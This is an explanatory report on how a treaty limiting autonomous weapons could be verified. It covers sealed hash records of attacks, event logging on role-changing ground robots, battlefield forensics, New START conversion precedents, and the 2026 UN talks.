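Suppose a state has promised not to use weapons that choose their own targets. The six-mode vehicle can be a carrier, a weapon whose operator chooses each target, or an autonomous weapon, and only the confirmation flag separates the last two. Even if the state shows an inspector the flag and the code behind it, a soldier can change the flag after the inspector leaves.

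### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They also expect armies to reject such inspections as far too intrusive. Writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on armed robots, they propose checking after an attack that a person ordered it. Their scheme has six steps:

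1. The operator's console stores the video and other data the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The codes could be in physical keys without which the weapon does not work.
2. The stretch of data that ends with the command to attack becomes the primary record. The state keeps it.
3. A program computes a hash of this record, and a tamper-proof device at the console stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to everyone. They call the stored pair a use-of-force identifier.
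4. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier to this box.
5. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the identifiers. They do not see the records.
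6. If there is good reason to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record and computes its hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The inspectors also compare the two times, because a command can have caused a shot only if it came first. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by nearly two seconds a day, or about five minutes in six months, which is enough to reverse the recorded order of a command and a shot. The boxes would therefore have to compare clocks whenever they were in contact.

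A matching hash does not show that the record was true when the console made it. A state could let a program choose the target and send the command while an actor moved the controls for the camera. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge the difficulty of proving that a particular person gave a command, and aim only to make the evidence hard to forge. The state would have to prepare the false record before or during the attack, because the glass box stores the hash at once. Doing this for hundreds of attacks would involve many soldiers, any of whom might reveal the deception.

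The claim that a stolen database of identifiers would contain only "strings of gibberish" is too optimistic. That is true of the hashes, but each identifier also includes a time. Anyone who could link the identifiers to registered weapons would learn when each weapon had fired, and so how busy each unit had been.

The proposed treaty would also set a demanding standard for human control, requiring the commander to have enough information to judge an attack without relying on machine target recognition. The six-mode vehicle would probably not meet this standard even with the flag on, because its detector picks out objects for the operator. An inspector could see this in the stored video, which would show the detector's boxes on the screen.

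Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defensive weapons that must react faster than people can, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, if the weapons protect places or vehicles with people inside. Under this rule, an unmanned carrier hauling water could not have an automatic gun against drones, though it perhaps could while carrying a casualty. American policy, by contrast, exempts supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles.

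### Altmann's case that a ban is verifiable

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argued that such a scheme could support a ban on autonomous weapons. He would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see bomb bays, gun mounts and the attachment points under a wing. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon, so he proposes requiring an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon.

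He also specifies that the treaty organisation would open the records only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks to check at random or challenge particular ones, for example because a weapon reacted suspiciously fast. The 2013 paper provided only for requests based on suspicion.

If inspectors choose records at random, they can also use the zero-failure rule to calculate how many to open. If 1 attack in 20 were illegal, inspectors who opened 59 records would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one illegal attack. This assumes that the state registers its illegal attacks along with the legal ones, which a cheating state would try to avoid.

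Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used. He considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. He quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann partly agrees, since he accepts that inspectors cannot confirm in advance that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously.

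Altmann claims that checks after the fact can give "an adequate degree of certainty", but nobody has yet shown this in a trial. He calls for the scheme to be developed and tested, and for a systematic study of how states might cheat. Weapons that destroy themselves in an attack need separate rules. He proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but this would fail if the enemy were jamming the link.

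### Sealed records on a supply vehicle

The scheme's boxes record only attacks, so a vehicle that only carries water produces the same empty list as an armed vehicle whose crew has unplugged the box. In the Ukrainian brigade where combat made up 2 percent of tasks, the other 98 percent would produce no entries. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need the boxes to record other events as well.

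| Event to record | What it tells an inspector | What could reveal a missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| A crew connects or removes a gun | When the carrier became a weapon | A dated photograph of the vehicle with a gun |
| A soldier inserts or removes the arming plug | Whether the gun could receive power | The plug is in its socket, but the last entry has it out |
| The vehicle enters or leaves Engage | When its role changed | The weapon's box has a shot outside any period in Engage |
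| The gun fires | When an attack took place | Ammunition records or barrel wear point to more shots |
| Someone changes the flag or the software | When the degree of autonomy could have changed | The installed files don't match the last recorded hash |
| An hour passes | That the box was working | A gap in the hourly entries |

The hourly entry is the easiest addition and perhaps the most useful. Six months of entries would take about 4,400 short lines, and each could include the hash of the line before, so deleting one would break the chain. If there were gaps, an inspector could ask why one brigade's boxes failed so often during an offensive. A gap would not prove cheating, since batteries fail and shells destroy vehicles.

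The best evidence of an unrecorded command would be a shot recorded in the weapon's box with no matching identifier from a console. The box needs its own sensor, such as one that detects both recoil and current in the firing circuit, because software that fires without permission could also fail to signal the box. Jamming can produce the same pattern after a lawful order, because the console sends its identifier only after the attack and the operator might lose the link before then. The console would still hold its part of the evidence, which inspectors could check.

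Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. An unarmed carrier is not a weapon, so it could leave the factory without a recording box, and a brigade workshop could later fit it with a gun. Building the box into the gun turret would solve much of this problem, because the box would go wherever the turret went. It would not help with a carrier that a crew packs with explosives. It also would not record a supply vehicle's part in finding a howitzer for another unit to attack, because the vehicle never fires.

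Recording more events would also make the scheme harder for states to accept. Even sealed entries would show how often an army arms its carriers and when it updates their software, which would be useful to a rival.

### Evidence from the battlefield

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes checks that need much less cooperation from the state under suspicion. Arms control has traditionally focused on detecting production, which works for nuclear weapons because they need rare materials and large plants. But a simple autonomous weapon can be built with basic programming skills, and hobbyists have made paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. This weakens Gubrud and Altmann's hope that states would struggle to hide the development of autonomous weapons, although a reliable weapon for war still requires far more testing than a paintball turret.

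Kallenborn proposes observing how weapons behave in use and examining any that other states obtain. His first sign of autonomy is speed. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to the simplest signal and much longer to judge a target, so a gun that fires within a tenth of a second of a truck's appearance almost certainly fired without its operator's command. But the observer has to know when the truck came into the gun's view, and a designer could hide this speed by adding a two-second delay.

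The number of drones is another sign of autonomy, because people can hardly control hundreds of them individually. Kallenborn concedes that drones following pre-programmed routes by satellite navigation can look similar, and arms controllers have shown little concern about autonomy in navigation. Drones that adapt together to unexpected events would be better evidence.

Recovered machines can supply logs, images and hardware. According to Kallenborn, a drone with no means of receiving remote commands probably operated autonomously. Examiners should look for a fibre-optic connector as well as a radio, since some drones receive commands through a cable. Kallenborn also argues that the presence of a specialised AI chip proves little, but that its absence is strong evidence against autonomous capability. The claim about absence seems too strong for weapons in general, since software like the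 Harpy's can match radar signals without an AI chip.

For a vehicle that changes role, an inspector has to ask separately what the vehicle was doing and how much it was deciding.

| Sign | Does it distinguish supply from targeting? | Does it distinguish remote control from autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun mount, firing cable or powder residue | Yes | No |
| Route log with stops at depots and aid posts | Partly, since armed vehicles also visit depots | No |
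| Stored target profiles | Yes, if they are for weapons or military vehicles | No, because an operator may use them too |
| Reaction faster than a person's | No, because a supply vehicle also brakes by itself | Yes |
| Many vehicles adapting together | No, because a convoy can do this | Partly |
| No means of receiving commands | No | Yes |
| Confirmation flag in the memory | No | Yes, for the moment when the vehicle stopped working |

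Only the first three rows help establish a role, and only the first is visible without opening the machine. The last row can be decisive, but an army that expects to lose a vehicle could program it to erase the setting. Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators don't have reference copies for them as they do for commercial models. He does not expect forensics to settle every case or to stop all use of autonomous weapons.

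The enemy is the state most likely to recover a vehicle, and it has a motive to tamper with the evidence. A neutral laboratory should therefore copy the vehicle's memory before either side analyses it, and a record should be kept of everyone who has handled the vehicle.

In the best-known allegation, a 2021 United Nations report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as having hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Türkiye's defence industry agency denied that the drone had operated in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could have the technology. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information still does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

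### Converted bombers and missile tubes

The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Its inspectors faced a related problem, because the same type of bomber can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. A state could remove a bomber or missile launcher from its total by converting it so that it could no longer perform its nuclear role. The treaty required observable differences between converted and unconverted weapons. The owner had to show the other side the first conversion of each type, and the other side's inspectors could check later ones.

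The American B-1B bomber is an example of an aircraft whose weapons were limited by physical changes that inspectors could see. According to a US Air Force fact sheet, engineers welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for cruise-missile pylons so that the pylons no longer fitted. They also removed cable connectors in the weapon bays so that the arming signal could not reach a nuclear bomb. An inspector could check both changes without learning much about the rest of the aircraft.

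Other conversions under New START led to a dispute. The United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers could no longer serve their nuclear roles, and objected that the United States could reverse the changes. American officials replied that their procedures met the treaty's requirements, and the two governments never publicly settled the matter. The dispute arose even though the submarines and bombers were large and Russian inspectors could visit them. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty before the pandemic halted them in 2020.

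The most useful lesson for vehicles that change role is to make the change require a physical alteration. A state that promised to keep certain carriers unarmed could weld plates over their gun mounts, remove the firing cables, and show one of the modified carriers to the other side. Inspectors could also treat every carrier with a usable mount as armed, even without a gun. That would avoid arguments about intention, but it would count many vehicles that only ever carry water as armed.

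An exhibition reveals much less about a vehicle's software than about its hardware. Inspectors can learn from one converted bomber what to look for on the next, but seeing one vehicle wait for confirmation tells them nothing about the program in another. Comparing hashes of the software would help if inspectors could read each vehicle's memory with their own equipment. Few armies would allow this, and the result would hold only until the next update.

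The time needed to reverse a change also matters. Restoring a bomber requires skilled work, and if that work takes weeks in a hangar, the other side has a chance to notice. A soldier in a tent can clear a software flag in seconds. An inspector should therefore ask how long it would take to undo each safeguard and whether anyone outside could detect the work.

Inspectors could also check only a small share of the robots. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At that rate, if each visit covered 50 ground robots, inspectors would see 900 a year, or about 4 percent of the 22,000 that Ukraine's ministry had contracted for 2026 by the summer. A random sample of that size could reveal widespread cheating but would probably miss cheating by a single brigade.

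### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

No treaty yet requires states to accept any of these checks on autonomous weapons. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the UN expert group whose definition delegates had long disputed held its last two sessions under its old mandate in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

At a later meeting, the chair summarised the elements in the group's final report, according to the United Nations transcript. The elements characterise the weapons, affirm that international humanitarian law applies, and require control and human judgment. They also cover ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life and responsibility for its use. The chair's summary mentions no inspections, exchange of records or other means for one state to check another.

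According to Sari's article for the Lieber Institute, the June draft required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This could have helped an inspector, because armies would need logs to make those functions traceable, but the wording alone would not let another state read the logs. The final report may also differ from the June draft, since Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

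States also disagree about what the report requires. Russia wants each state to decide on its own forms and methods of human control. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the text creates no new legal standards and does not call for constant direct control of a weapon. Under either reading, an inspector who used perfect records to prove that nobody had ordered a particular shot might still not have proved a breach, so Altmann's scheme needs a clearer rule than states have accepted.

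Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed that any binding instrument also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Inspectors with access to a vehicle's stored target profiles could check part of the limit on targets. The ban would be harder to check on a vehicle that changes role, because its person detector may be there only to make it brake for people.

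The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended early on 21 November, had to decide what to do next. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries proposed starting negotiations, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

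The expert group will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty is still possible. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had stopped the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. If states cannot agree to discuss compliance with that convention, they are unlikely to accept glass boxes on their weapons soon.

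A treaty could still be worth having without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the convention's bans on blinding lasers and on fragments invisible to X-rays have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. But armies probably had little need for either weapon, and they have a stronger motive to cheat on autonomy, since a weapon that doesn't wait for its operator can fire first.

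Governments can try sealed records without waiting for the UN talks. Altmann suggests that states could use them voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and later confirming that a record is genuine. Two friendly armies could test this on a few dozen ground robots and assign a team on each side to cheat. They would learn how often jamming, dead batteries and destroyed vehicles make honest records look suspicious. Negotiators will need to know this before they can write a rule about missing records.
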